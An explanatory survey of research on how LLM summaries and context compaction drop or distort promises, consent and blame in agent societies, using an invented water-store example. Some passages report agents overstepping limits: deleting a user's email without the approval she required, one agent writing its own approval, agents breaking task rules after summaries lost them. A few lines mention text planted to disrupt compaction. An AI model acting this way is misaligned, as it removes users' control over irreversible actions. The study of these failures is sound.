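# How summaries distort the record of conflict between AI agents

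## How agents in a society remember each other

An AI agent is a program that repeatedly calls a large language model and carries out the actions specified in the model's output, such as sending a message, casting a vote or moving goods in a simulated town. An agent society is a group of these agents that interact repeatedly in one environment and can remember each other. Researchers use these societies to study how agents form ties, govern themselves and come into conflict, and the runs have become long. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) ran five worlds of ten agents each for 15 days. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (Alisch, Murthy and colleagues, 2026) put fifty agents on three simulated social-media platforms and repeated the run ten times from the same starting point.

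Agents that deal with each other over a long period can make agreements and break them. A defection is an act that benefits the actor at the others' expense or breaks an agreement, such as taking more than an agreed share. Retaliation is a harmful or uncooperative act in response to an earlier defection. An agent's conflict record is whatever its memory contains about who defected, promised, retaliated, apologized or made repairs, and in what order.

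In long runs, a language model usually condenses the history of conflict into a shorter text, and agents base later decisions on that summary. If the summary omits a broken promise or blames the wrong agent for it, an agent that relies on it may trust a partner it has reason to avoid or punish one that did nothing wrong. It is hard to say how often this happens, because no known study varies only the model that writes the summary and then measures both how much the summary distorts the record and how much retaliation follows. Much of the evidence therefore comes from news summaries, office dialogue and coding tasks.

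### Why agents do not reread the full history

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its context window is the maximum number of tokens it can process in one call. Alisch and colleagues' agents had a context window of 65,536 tokens. The model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so anything that should affect an agent's decision about a neighbour must be in the text the agent sends for that call.

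Agents often keep a full transcript, but reading it is difficult. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model's reasoning gets worse as its input grows, an effect known as context rot, so developers have a motive to shorten the history well before it reaches the limit. Rereading the history is also expensive. If Claude Fable 5, a commercial model with a window of 1,000,000 tokens, wrote a fresh 100,000-token summary of an 800,000-token coding session for every query, each query would cost $8 for reading the history and $5 for writing the summary, and the writing alone would take about 26 minutes. Ten agents that each did this before a single decision would spend $130 in total.

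Deployed agents keep their full history in storage and work from a condensed version. Replacing a long history with a shorter text as it nears the context limit is called compaction. When the context fills up again, the next compaction summarizes the previous summary plus whatever has happened since, so it can't recover details that the first one dropped.

Simple simulations can work without a full memory architecture. *The Energy Society* (2026), which simulates cooperation under survival pressure, gives its agents plain action logs instead. Longer simulations with more dialogue need to condense their records, because weeks of conversation among ten agents fill a context window much faster than a list of moves.

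### From event log to decision

*Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) studies how an agent's memory decays over dozens of sessions. It divides memory into writing, storage, retrieval and use. An error can enter during writing, retrieval or use, and the agent's answer may look equally fluent in each case.

The record starts as an event log, a complete and unsummarized list of what the agents said and did. Anyone can check a summary against it. The platform of Akkil and colleagues logs every action, line of dialogue, vote and memory entry in a database, and the researchers used those records to catch deception. When an agent claimed to have no credits left, they compared the claim with its actual balance.

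Next, a summarizer writes the memory. The summarizer is the model and prompt that produce the condensed history, whether or not the same model also chooses the agent's actions. It must select what to keep before anyone knows what will matter, which Zhu and colleagues call the write-before-query barrier. For example, a promise in the first week of a season to take at most 10 units of water is one remark among hundreds, and it becomes the most important line in the log only when an agent takes 25 units.

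Retrieval comes third. When the stored memory is too long to send whole, the system picks out the entries that seem to bear on the present situation. The classic recipe comes from Park, Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Agents*, who populated a simulated village called Smallville with 25 agents and ran it for two game days. Each agent had a memory stream, a list of everything it had observed, and the system scored each entry by adding three numbers, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

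score = recency + importance + relevance

Recency falls by half a percent for every game hour since the system last fetched the entry. Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that the language model assigns when it creates the entry; cleaning a room got a 2 and asking a crush out on a date got an 8. Relevance measures how close the entry is in meaning to the current situation. Before scaling, an entry that nobody has fetched for a week of game time has a recency of about 0.43, and after three weeks about 0.08, so whether the system retrieves an old promise depends mostly on its importance and relevance. According to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), most retrieval-based memories still use this scheme.

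Retrieval can also return only some of the relevant memories. Tom, one of the Smallville agents, recalled that he meant to discuss the local election at a Valentine's Day party, but in the same answer he was unsure whether there was a party. Retrieval had returned the entry with his plan but not the one with the invitation.

Even Smallville relied on summaries at the last stage, when an agent decided how to act. Before an agent reacted to a neighbour, the system queried the agent's memory about their relationship and what the neighbour was doing, and the model condensed the results into a short paragraph. The agent chose its reaction and its words based on that paragraph. So an agent may still decide without the full story, even when the complete log is in storage.

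Alisch and colleagues tested whether written memory steers what agents do by swapping the accumulated memories of two agents while keeping each agent's persona, the fixed description of its character. Across twenty pairs, the recipient's results on a battery of personality measures moved about 60% of the way toward the donor's, slightly farther than when the researchers swapped the personas and kept the memories. In a running world, an agent restarted with another's memory and conversation history behaved like the other agent from its next turn on. This is direct evidence from an agent society that memory steers behavior. However, all twenty pairs shared the same strongly authoritarian donor, and the swap replaced a whole memory, which is a far larger change than one wrong line about a broken promise.

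### Kinds of summary memory

Smallville kept a full log of each agent's experiences. Two or three times a day, the model also wrote reflections, which were general conclusions drawn from recent entries, and stored them in the same log with pointers to those entries. Park and colleagues didn't simply summarize everything because that could make an agent's answers vague. When they condensed all the experiences of an agent named Isabella to fit the context window and asked what she was passionate about, she gave a vague answer about collaborations and cleanliness in a cafe. When they used selected memories instead, she talked about making people feel welcome and about her party. Many later systems condense anyway because their histories are much longer than Smallville's two days.

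A one-off compaction is the crudest method. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, sends the whole conversation to the model with a fixed prompt once the token count passes a threshold, then replaces the conversation with the resulting summary. Google's Gemini CLI does much the same, while Anthropic's Claude Code first tries lighter steps such as shrinking bulky tool outputs. Tirmazi and colleagues describe these mechanisms for coding agents, and applying them to a society is an extrapolation. *Momento* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that hold conversations over many sessions, uses a less drastic variant that keeps the most recent 80% of the context budget word for word and shrinks only the older part. In a quarrel, that rule would favour the ending, because the retaliation would still be in the context window in full after the provocation had been reduced to a clause.

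With a running summary, the model rewrites its memory after every session, merging the old summary with the new events. Zhu and colleagues limited these summaries to 2% of the length of the history they covered. If a second attempt was still too long, they cut off the end. In one of their cases, a user mentioned a favourite cosmetics brand only once, in session 4. The line about it was 40% of the way through the summary by session 8 and 93% by session 30, and by session 35 the cuts had removed it. This case involved a personal assistant and no conflict, but under a similar length limit, a promise made at the start of a season and never repeated would be at the same risk.

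In the other main approach, the model extracts separate facts from the dialogue and stores each as its own note. Mem0, a widely available memory tool, extracts facts from each exchange and decides whether to add, update or delete a note. *SelfMem* (2026), which uses Mem0 as a baseline, warns that extraction can omit relevant information or merge it incorrectly, and that a search may later fail to find the right note. Updating notes can also distort the record of a conflict. If "broke an agreement" replaces "keeps agreements", the note is current but the history of good conduct is lost.

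In another form of note-keeping, the agent manages its own notebook. Zhu and colleagues warned the model in its prompt that "the notebook is all you will remember", and after one session a small model responded by deleting 86 notes and keeping 5.

Current societies combine several of these. In the 2026 platform of Akkil and colleagues, each agent can search a timestamped record of events that the system writes automatically. It also writes periodic self-summaries, called diaries, and later rereads them. A third store tracks its relationship with every other agent, including alliance, conflict, level of trust and recent interactions. Agents can also attach one of 20 labels to each other, such as collaborator or rival. The labels condense the most, since "rival" gives neither the cause of the rivalry nor who started it. In the world that ran on Google's Gemini 3 Flash, punches, thefts and arson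 continued throughout the 15 days, but none of the eleven indicators the researchers used to score their worlds measures whether a diary or a label matches the event log.

### Why cooperation can depend on the record

The prisoner's dilemma, from game theory, is a simple model of the stakes. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The table gives the points one player earns.

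| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Player defects | 5 | 1 |

When the game is played only once, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Defecting earns 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. But when both defect, each earns 1, although each would have earned 3 if both had cooperated.

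Repetition changes this if the players can respond to earlier moves. The best-known strategy that does so is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. Let w be the probability that the pair plays another round. Against tit-for-tat, a player who always cooperates has an expected total of 3/(1 − w) points. A player who always defects gets 5 points in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 5 + w/(1 − w). A player who alternates, starting with a defection, gets 5 and 0 in turn, for an expected total of 5/(1 − w²). When w is 0.9, the three totals are 30, 14 and about 26. Always cooperating is a best reply to tit-for-tat as long as w is at least 2/3.

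The result depends on memory. A partner with no record of the last round cannot base its next move on it, so defecting has no later consequences from that partner, and the argument for defecting in a single game applies to every round. A partner with a wrong record can respond, but it responds to something that did not happen.

An agent playing tit-for-tat only has to remember each partner's last move, and in the textbook game that move is clearly either cooperation or defection. Agents in a society have a harder task, because whether an act is a defection depends on what somebody promised or allowed beforehand. *ContextFact* (2026), a memory system for conversational agents, builds on a related observation about dialogue, that a fact should be stored with its reasons and outcome even when they came up in distant parts of the conversation.

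### An invented example: the water store

The following case is invented. Ada, Ben and Cal are agents who share a water store for a season, and the event log reads:

1. Ben promises to take at most 10 units for the season.
2. Ben takes 10 units.
3. Cal takes 14 units with Ada's consent.
4. Ben takes 25 units and calls it an accident.
5. Ada takes 20 units in reply.
6. Ben apologizes and returns 5 units.

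Ben's first withdrawal used up his allowance, so all 25 units of his second break his promise, and after returning 5 he is still 20 over. Ada's 20 units are retaliation. Cal took more than the maximum Ben had promised to keep to, but Ada consented and Cal had made no promise. The log shows that Ben called his act an accident, but not that it was one.

A faithful summary fits in two sentences: "Ben promised to take at most 10 units for the season and took 10, and Cal then took 14 with Ada's consent. Ben later took 25 more and called it an accident, Ada took 20 in reply, and Ben apologized and returned 5." *TiMem* (2026), another conversational memory system, requires something similar of its summarizer, which must report events in chronological order, state who did what, when and why, and add nothing that merely seems reasonable.

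A summary can depart from the log in four basic ways.

| Distortion | What the summary does | Faulty line |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Leaves out an event that is in the log | "Ben took 10 units as promised, Cal took 14 with Ada's consent, and Ada later took 20." |
| Misattribution | Assigns an act or statement to the wrong agent | "Cal took 25 units and called it an accident." |
| Softening | Describes the conflict as milder, more accidental or less clearly someone's doing than the log supports | "Ben accidentally took a little extra, and he and Ada settled it." |
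| Hardening | Describes the conflict as graver, more deliberate or more frequent than the log supports | "Ben kept raiding the store and lied about it every time." |

Every clause of the omission line is true, so the distortion is hard to catch without the log. The line leaves out Ben's 25 units, which makes Ada's retaliation look like an unprovoked grab. The softening line presents Ben's excuse as fact by using the word "accidentally". The hardening line describes one excessive withdrawal as a habit and alleges a lie for which the log contains no evidence.

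The categories can also overlap in their effects. Suppose the summarizer keeps the mention of Cal's 14 units but drops the words "with Ada's consent". This counts as a small omission, but it makes a permitted act look like a defection. If Ada reads the summary weeks later, she could punish Cal for something she had allowed.

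## Defections and promises that summaries leave out

A summarizer has to choose what to keep before anyone knows what will matter, and its prompt usually steers it towards whatever helps finish the current task. Both conditions make it more likely to drop promises. Three recent studies measured how often compaction loses a user's standing instructions to an assistant, which are similar to promises. No agent in those studies made a promise to another agent or defected against one, so applying their numbers to an agent society is an inference.

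### What mathematics can show about lost information

Tirmazi and colleagues describe compaction as a game. An opponent chooses a history, and the summarizer turns it into a message of at most B bits. A question arrives only after the message is written, and a model has to answer it from the message alone. Computer scientists have long studied the same situation as one-way communication, where a sender who has some data sends a single message to a receiver without knowing the receiver's question.

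The two problems are identical because both consist of the same pair of functions. The summarizer or sender maps a history to a message, and the reader or receiver maps that message and a question to an answer. Any B-bit scheme for one problem is therefore a B-bit scheme for the other, with the same errors. So the smallest summary that can answer a given set of questions within a given error rate is exactly as long as the shortest message that can, and known minimum lengths for messages also apply to summaries.

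Suppose a season's log contains 1,000 withdrawals of water, 20 of which broke a promise. Ada may later need to know whether any given withdrawal was one of the 20. A summary that always gives her the right answer must identify those 20 out of about 3.4 × 10⁴¹ possible sets. Telling that many sets apart takes 138 bits (the base-2 logarithm of the number), whichever model writes or reads the summary. With fewer bits, the summary will give a wrong answer for at least one of the possible sets.

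But 138 bits is only about 17 characters of ordinary text, so the theorem doesn't prevent a short summary from recording who broke a promise. The minimum length grows with the number of questions the summary might need to answer, such as who consented, what excuse was given, whether an apology followed, and the same questions for every subject other than water. A short summary can't answer all of these questions, and the summarizer determines which ones it leaves unanswered.

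A written summary also has a provable advantage over a memory that can only keep or drop whole entries. Suppose there are 1,024 possible events, and naming each one takes 10 bits. A summary can record exactly which events happened in 1,024 bits, using one bit per event for yes or no. A memory that can only copy entries needs up to 10,240 bits.

Real summarizers can fall far short of these limits. Tirmazi and colleagues had Anthropic's compaction service, running Claude Opus 4.8, condense a list of 15,000 web addresses. They stated in the prompt that the only later questions would be whether a given address was on the list. In three runs, the model got between 50.5% and 55.5% of the answers wrong, no better than guessing. With the whole list in view, it was wrong 2% of the time. A Bloom filter, a standard data structure for this purpose, would have been wrong about a third of the time at the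 same size as the summary. The summaries described the list's general character (phishing pages, Canadian hockey) and kept almost none of the addresses.

This was one service on one artificial task, and 15,000 arbitrary strings are harder to condense than a quarrel. But a summary of a conflict could fail in the same way, with a line such as "relations over water were often tense", which is accurate but useless to an agent that needs to know whether Ben broke his promise in the second week.

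The theorem covers a single compaction, the most favourable case, and assumes that nobody chooses the question after reading the summary. In a society, an agent with access to a partner's memory could break exactly the promises missing from it. Tirmazi and colleagues leave that case open.

### How a promise resembles a standing instruction

*Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) is about promises that chatbots make but cannot keep, such as a promise of a reminder tomorrow from a program that won't run tomorrow. Its definition of a commitment comes from older work on software agents. A debtor owes a creditor some action within a set period once a condition holds, unless something releases the debtor. In the water store, Ben is the debtor and the agents who share the store are the creditors. He owes it to them to keep his withdrawals to 10 units for the season, unless they release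 him by agreeing to more.

The compaction literature has a corresponding idea, the side constraint. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a user's requirement or preference about how the model should carry out a task, which applies until the user revises or revokes it or its scope ends. Removing the constraint leaves the task the same but changes which behaviour is acceptable. For example, "Show me the draft before sending anything from now on" is a side constraint on the task of emailing Sarah. Like Ben's promise, it takes one sentence, comes up while the conversation is about something else, and stays binding long after anyone last mentioned it.

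Common compaction prompts leave little room for defections or promises. Anthropic's default prompt describes the summary's purpose as continuity, so that the model can keep making progress on the task, and lists the current state, next steps and lessons learned. A promise about water fits none of these unless water is the current task. The Pi prompt, which the open-source assistant OpenClaw uses, has a heading for constraints and preferences but specifies those "mentioned by user", so one agent's promise to another has no obvious place there.

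If a summary of an assistant's history leaves out a user's standing instruction, the user can usually still remember giving it. But a promise between agents depends on both agents' artificial memories. If Ben's summary leaves out a promise he made to Ada, he may break it unintentionally, and if Ada's summary leaves it out, she can't tell that he broke it.

A defection is an event, and summarizers are generally prompted to report what has been done. A summary may therefore be more likely to keep "Ben took 25 units" than the promise that made it a breach, though none of these studies measured that. If only the withdrawal is kept, the record shows that Ben took the units but not that he defected.

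### How much CONPACT found missing

Wang and colleagues built a test suite called CONPACT to measure the loss of side constraints. They wrote 15 constraints by hand, three each about actions, information, working process, preferences and the form of the output. They added each constraint to a user's message in 50 long histories from each of three sources (chat, tool use and research), which made 750 cases per source. The histories were about 100,000 tokens long, roughly 80% of a 128,000-token context window. Each chat history combined an average of 128 real ChatGPT conversations. Each tool-use history combined about seven sessions of a software agent, and each research history recorded a single long search for an answer.

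In the standard condition, the first user message contained the constraint, which began "For the rest of this session". After compaction, GPT-5.4 judged whether a reader could still recover the constraint from the compacted text. A human labelled 50 of the summaries without seeing GPT-5.4's verdicts and matched its verdicts on all 50. The table shows the percentage of constraints that survived.

| Compaction method | Chat | Tool use | Research |
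|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the last five turns | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| LLMLingua-2, which deletes individual tokens | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemma-4-E4B, Anthropic prompt | 2.0 | 12.5 | 3.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, Anthropic prompt | 3.3 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic prompt | 1.3 | 18.5 | 8.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b, Pi prompt | 0.0 | 36.3 | 19.6 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic prompt | 28.3 | 53.7 | 26.0 |
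| GPT-5.4-mini, Pi prompt | 6.7 | 88.4 | 98.0 |

Wang and colleagues report an average retention of 17%, the plain mean of these 24 figures, but this is a poor guide to any particular system. It includes a method that keeps only the last five turns, which will almost always lose a constraint from the first message. The three open models that wrote real summaries average 9%, while GPT-5.4-mini, which read histories of 220,000 tokens in 300 cases per source, averages 50%. Without GPT-5.4-mini, the overall mean is 6%. With the same prompt, GPT-5.4-mini kept 98% of constraints in research histories and 7% in chats.

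Chats were the hardest source for most of the summarizing models to summarize. Wang and colleagues suggest this may be because chats have more turns and change subject. Weeks of conversation among ten agents would probably change subject at least as much.

A constraint's presence in the summary doesn't guarantee that the model obeys it, so Wang and colleagues also tested behaviour. After each compaction they gave gpt-oss-120b a question with two possible responses, one of which complied with the constraint. Since a model can pick the compliant response by luck or habit, they corrected the score:

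effective retention = (compliance after compaction − compliance without the constraint) / (compliance with a fresh reminder − compliance without the constraint)

"Without the constraint" means that the model read the full history and the constraint was never in it. The fresh reminder puts the constraint after the summary, immediately before the question. Suppose that out of 100 questions the model complies on 50 without the constraint, 60 after compaction and 90 with the reminder. Effective retention is (60 − 50) / (90 − 50), or 25%. Although the raw score after compaction is 60%, compliance improved by only a quarter as much as it would with a reminder. A value of 0 means that the model complies only as often as it would if the user had never stated the constraint.

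The measured values for the 100,000-token histories ran from 0% to 28%, but they compare each summary with a fresh reminder, which is a demanding standard. In the tool-use histories, gpt-oss-120b complied 46.1% of the time without the constraint and 98.4% of the time with a reminder after the best compactor's summary. When it read the entire history, including the constraint, it complied 65.1% of the time. That is only 36% on the same scale, not far above the best compactor's 28%. Much of the shortfall in this test therefore comes from the difficulty of using one early sentence in a very long text, which an agent would face even if it could read its full log.

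The results were different when the model could write its own replies and call tools. On six constraints whose effect was visible in behaviour, excluding replies the judge couldn't classify, compliance was 73.4% with the full history and 31.8% after compaction. It was 27.8% without the constraint and 99.7% with a reminder. If those last two rates are set as 0% and 100% retention, the model retained 63% with the full history and under 6% after compaction, so here compaction caused most of the loss. This test is closer to what an agent in a society does than a question with two options.

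### The inbox test

In February 2026 a director of AI alignment at Meta reported that OpenClaw had begun deleting her email although she had told it to confirm before acting. This prompted the study's most concrete experiment. Wang and colleagues set up a mailbox of 460 messages, about 157,000 tokens, and gave gpt-oss-120b tools to list, read and delete them. The user asked for suggestions of what to delete and added "don't act until I tell you to". The context was compacted once, using the Pi prompt, when it passed 100,000 tokens. Afterwards a scripted user wrote phrases such as "Keep going" and never approved a deletion.

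Twenty summaries, each continued with five different phrases, gave 100 sessions. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any session, but it deleted email after compaction in 30 of them.

The constraint survived in the summaries behind only 25 of the 100 sessions, even though the Pi prompt has a heading for constraints. Deletions occurred in 28 of the 75 sessions without the constraint and 2 of the 25 with it. In one session, the new summary also described the task as deleting promotional and spam messages, when the original request was only for suggestions.

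The 100 sessions aren't independent, since they share 20 summaries. The lost sentence also doesn't explain all the deletions, because the agent still deleted email in 13 sessions when the user restated the constraint in the first message after compaction. In one of those sessions, the agent wrote its own approval-like statement and acted on it. Still, the experiment follows the whole path from a dropped sentence to a harmful act, which few studies of memory do.

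### Length, position, repetition and wording

Summaries of longer histories left out more. In the tool-use source, retention reached about 90% when the history was 10,000 tokens long and fell as it grew to 100,000. The summaries barely grew. With the Pi prompt, gpt-oss-120b's summaries averaged 533 tokens for the short histories and 631 for those ten times as long, which left much less space for each event.

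A constraint's position mattered almost as much. The same model and prompt kept 36% of constraints from the first user message, 57% from the middle one and 80% from the last. Wang and colleagues attribute this to distance from the compaction instruction, which comes at the end of the text. When they tested this by halving the histories to 50,000 tokens, retention rose by 23 percentage points for the first message, 13 for the middle and 1 for the last, as their explanation predicts.

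Repeating a constraint at random places in a chat history raised retention quickly over the first ten repetitions, but the gains levelled off by about thirty. In a separate set of 126 constraints from real software issues, even the method that keeps only the last five turns retained 17.5%, because the agent had sometimes happened to restate the constraint while it worked. No method retained more than 28.6% of that set.

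The wording of a constraint made a modest difference to whether it was kept. With the Anthropic prompt, gpt-oss-120b kept 9.1% of bare constraints in tool-use histories. It kept 18.5% when they were worded with "For the rest of this session", 22.0% with "This is an important constraint" and 24.1% with both. On average, constraints on working process were kept least often. Preferences were usually kept most often, but their highest average was only 36%.

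Changing the summarizer's prompt had a larger effect on chats. Telling it to preserve every lasting constraint raised retention from 1.3% to 24.8% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% for Qwen3. The summaries still lost most constraints, and Wang and colleagues retained many more with a separate extractor that stores constraints outside the summary.

### Why good task scores can hide the loss

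Most of CONPACT's summarizers are fairly small open models, so stronger ones might not have the problem. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) tested large commercial models on coding and research tasks that take hours. One benchmark, ProgramBench, requires an agent to rebuild a program from scratch. Its opening message contains three rules: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 of the three rules per summary, GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76, and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73. GPT-5.3-Codex omitted all three in 80% of its summaries. The summarization prompt had included an explicit request for constraints that should persist. The first summary of a run omitted about one rule on average, and later summaries omitted more.

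Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real sessions in which people worked with a coding agent. Users had stated 269 constraints, and 19% of these were lost at the next compaction. A second judge from another model family put the loss at 24.5%. The rate varied widely by type of constraint. Summaries dropped 6% of requirements about what to build, 36% of instructions about how to work, and 37% of limits on what the agent was allowed to touch.

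The gap between 81% and CONPACT's 17% probably has several causes. The models differ, and so do the constraints. Wang and colleagues inserted theirs into unrelated histories, while the users' constraints concerned the current work, and over a third of them described the product itself. Promises between agents seem more like limits on conduct than product requirements, so the 36% and 37% figures are more relevant for strong models. Both figures come from small groups of instructions, however (39 for working process).

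Losses of this size hardly showed in the task scores. For Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, Salle and colleagues found similar scores whether compaction began at 160,000 or 380,000 tokens, although GPT-5.4 averaged about 15 compactions per run at the lower setting and 2 at the higher. They attribute this to the goal staying the same and the work being saved in files. An agent that forgets which function it was writing can check the file, but it can't recover a rule against using the internet that way, because the rule exists only in the conversation. When the researchers gave every rule-breaking run a score of zero, scores did fall as compactions accumulated, but runs with many compactions are also longer and offer more chances to cheat.

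Agents in a society can look up how much water is in the store or who owns a field, but a promise or an act of consent may exist only in old dialogue. A society could therefore lose most of its record of promises while trading and building as fast as before, and measures of output would not reveal the loss.

It is less certain that agents break a rule more often once the summary has dropped it. In ProgramBench, agents broke dropped rules in 23 of 3,940 opportunities (0.6%) and retained rules in 3 of 1,040 (0.3%). In the users' sessions, the rates were 7 of 24 for dropped rules and 26 of 137 for retained ones. Both differences are in the expected direction, but both could be due to chance, so Salle and colleagues don't claim a causal link. In 10 of Claude Opus 4.6's 12 rule-breaking runs on two of the tasks, the agent broke the rule before any compaction. Salle and colleagues add that breaking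 a rule may instead cause the summary to drop it, because an agent in the middle of a forbidden act has little incentive to restate the rule. An agent that breaks a promise and also writes the summary may have the same reason to leave the promise out.

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) found a much larger difference when summaries left out a policy. Chen gave agents a policy, let them work until their history was compacted into a summary, and then made a request that would violate the policy. Agents never violated it in the 90 episodes where the summary kept the policy, but did in 38% of the 315 where it didn't. Some of the histories contained text planted to disrupt the compaction. Chen also had models act on each other's summaries. GLM-5.1 violated the policy in 7% of episodes with its own summaries and 53% with DeepSeek's, while DeepSeek violated it in 93% with its own and 13% with GLM's.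 Each combination had only 15 episodes, but the violation rate depended more on which model wrote the summary than on which model acted on it. When Chen cut the summary limit from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the policy fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Chen's final request always called for the forbidden act, whereas half of the dropped constraints in the users' sessions never came up again. A missing rule has no effect until a situation arises where it applies. Agents who draw water from the same store every week would constantly meet such situations, so a lost promise about water may resemble Chen's tests more than a lost rule in a coding session does.

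### Which conflict events are most exposed

No study has measured how often summaries omit each kind of conflict event. The ranking below is an inference from the effects of position, repetition and relevance to the task. It applies those effects to the invented water store and assumes that weeks of other business separate the events.

| Event | What bears on its survival | Expected risk of omission |
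|---|---|---|
| Ben promises to take at most 10 units | Stated once, at the start, with no effect on the stock | Highest |
| Ada consents to Cal's 14 units | Stated once, fairly early, with no effect on the stock | High |
| Ben takes 25 units | Happens once, but changes the stock everyone relies on | Moderate for the amount, higher for the broken promise |
| Ada takes 20 units in reply | Later, and changes the stock | Moderate for the amount, higher for the reason |
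| Ben apologizes and returns 5 units | Last event before compaction | Lowest |

A summary would be less likely to omit several withdrawals that broke the same promise than a single one, especially if the agents argued about each withdrawal, because every argument restates the promise. However, CONPACT repeated identical sentences, whereas agents in a dispute may each restate the promise in their own favour. A summarizer could then keep the promise but get its terms wrong.

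When a summary leaves out a promise, a broken promise to do something is harder to detect than a broken promise to refrain. If Ben promises to stay within a withdrawal limit and exceeds it, the log still shows the withdrawal. If he promises to refill the store by Friday and doesn't, the log has no entry showing the failure, so Ada can't tell that he broke a promise.

Summaries tend to drop brief, early remarks. This can clear Ben if a summary omits his promise, but it can also make Cal look guilty if the summary omits Ada's consent.

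## Wrong names, wrong order and invented events

A summary can keep every important event and still credit an act to the wrong agent, reverse the order of two events or report something that never happened. Most evidence on these errors comes from studies in which annotators compared summaries with chats between people, or between a person and an assistant. Applying the findings to conflicts between AI agents is an inference.

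### How each error changes the record

In a dialogue, speakers use "I" and "you" and spread one subject over several turns. A summarizer must turn this into a continuous third-person account that names who said what. *DIAL-SUMMER* (Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues, 2026) sorts the resulting errors into ten types. Two concern missing material, and another, guessing a speaker's gender or other identity, never occurred in the paper's sample. The other seven can all damage a conflict record. The table applies them to the invented water store, where Ben took 25 units beyond his promised 10, Ada took 20 in reply, and Ben apologized and returned 5. Cal's 14 units had Ada's consent.

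| Error | What the summary does | Faulty line | Effect on the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker misattribution | Swaps or confuses the speakers | "Cal promised to take at most 10 units." | Cal's permitted 14 units look like a breach, and Ben has no promise to break |
| Wrong turn sequence | Puts turns in the wrong order | "Ada took 20 units, and Ben then took 25." | Ada, who retaliated, looks like the aggressor |
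| Wrong linking | Joins details that belong to different things | "Cal took 14 units, and Ben took 25 with Ada's consent." | Ben's defection looks permitted |
| Changed meaning | Alters a word or phrase so that the sense changes | "Ben apologized and returned the water." | A return of 5 units looks like full repayment |
| Extrinsic conversation | Reports a statement that nobody made | "Ben warned Ada that he would need more than 10 units." | Ben seems to have given fair notice |
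| Extrinsic context | Adds an explanation of its own | "Ben took 25 units because Cal had taken 14." | Cal seems to have provoked Ben |
| Viewpoint distortion | Presents what a speaker said as fact | "Ben kept to 10 units for the season." | A broken promise looks like a kept one |

If a summary says that Cal made the broken promise when Ben did, it invents a defection by Cal and removes Ben's. If Ada relies on that summary, she may punish Cal and trust Ben.

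Summaries can also misorder events outside the quarrel itself. In one conversation from the sample, a person asked for fun shows to watch in the morning, the assistant suggested three, and the person then said they had meant talk shows. The summary put the wish for talk shows in the opening request, so the assistant seemed to have ignored it. Ramnath and colleagues saw many cases like this. The same error could make a permitted act look like a defection. If Cal takes 14 units and the group responds by agreeing on a limit of 10, a summary that puts the limit before the withdrawal makes it look as if Cal broke the limit.

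Viewpoint distortion is the error most specific to promises. A dialogue shows that a speaker claimed or intended something, but often not whether it was true or whether the speaker did it. In one example from Ramnath and colleagues, an assistant says that it is looking up a steak recipe online, and the faulty summary states that the assistant began looking one up, though nothing in the dialogue shows that it did. The researchers treat this error separately because its importance depends on the setting. It is acceptable in casual chat but a problem when a bank's customer talks to the bank's agent, and some earlier research on dialogue summaries didn't count it as an error.

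A conflict record must separate what agents said from what they did, since a defection is often just a broken promise. The same applies to excuses and claims of repair. If Ben says that he has returned everything, a summary that states "Ben returned everything" reports his claim as fact, though only the store's records can show whether it is true.

### How often these errors occur

Ramnath and colleagues used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to summarize conversations between a person and an AI assistant. They instructed the model to be faithful, clear and concise and to cover all key topics. Two annotators checked each of 192 summaries for each type of error, and the researchers settled any disagreements.

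Of these summaries, 70.3% contained at least one hallucination, meaning any error in the table except viewpoint distortion, which appeared in 20.8%. Most types of hallucination each appeared in roughly 15 to 30% of the summaries. At least one speaker or turn error other than a missed turn appeared in 24%, so wrong names and wrong order can each have affected at most that share.

These rates are high for such short texts. The conversations had between 4 and 20 turns and the summaries between 2 and 9 sentences, whereas a compaction may have to cover 100,000 tokens. Attribution was also easy, because the conversations had only two speakers, who took turns and were labeled "Human" and "Assistant". In a society of ten agents, a summarizer could attribute each act to any of nine wrong agents.

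The annotators were strict, however, and counted changing the title "Brooklyn 99" to "Brooklyn 90" as an error. The sample also covers only one summarizer, from 2024, and newer models may do better. Most types of error affected only one sentence on average when they occurred, so a faulty summary in this study was usually right about most things. But a single wrong sentence still matters if it blames the wrong agent for breaking an agreement.

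Wrong names, wrong order and wrong links mostly occurred in the middle of the summary. Viewpoint distortion came mostly at the start, because people often open by explaining why they want something and the summary repeats the explanation as fact. Invented statements and explanations were concentrated at the end, where the summarizer often added a closing comment. In a conflict record, the latest retaliation or apology would normally come at the end, so an invented explanation there would affect how an agent reads the act it is about to answer.

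Language models that check summaries catch only some of these errors. Ramnath and colleagues tested models on four of them using balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on faulty and sound summaries, so guessing scores 50%. GPT-5 scored 78% for both wrong order and viewpoint distortion, 71% for wrong names and 55% for changed meaning. No other model beat 52% on changed meaning. These low scores may be partly because the annotators were stricter about changes than the models were, but a model checking summaries would probably still miss many lines like "Ben returned the water".

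### Conclusions drawn from hints

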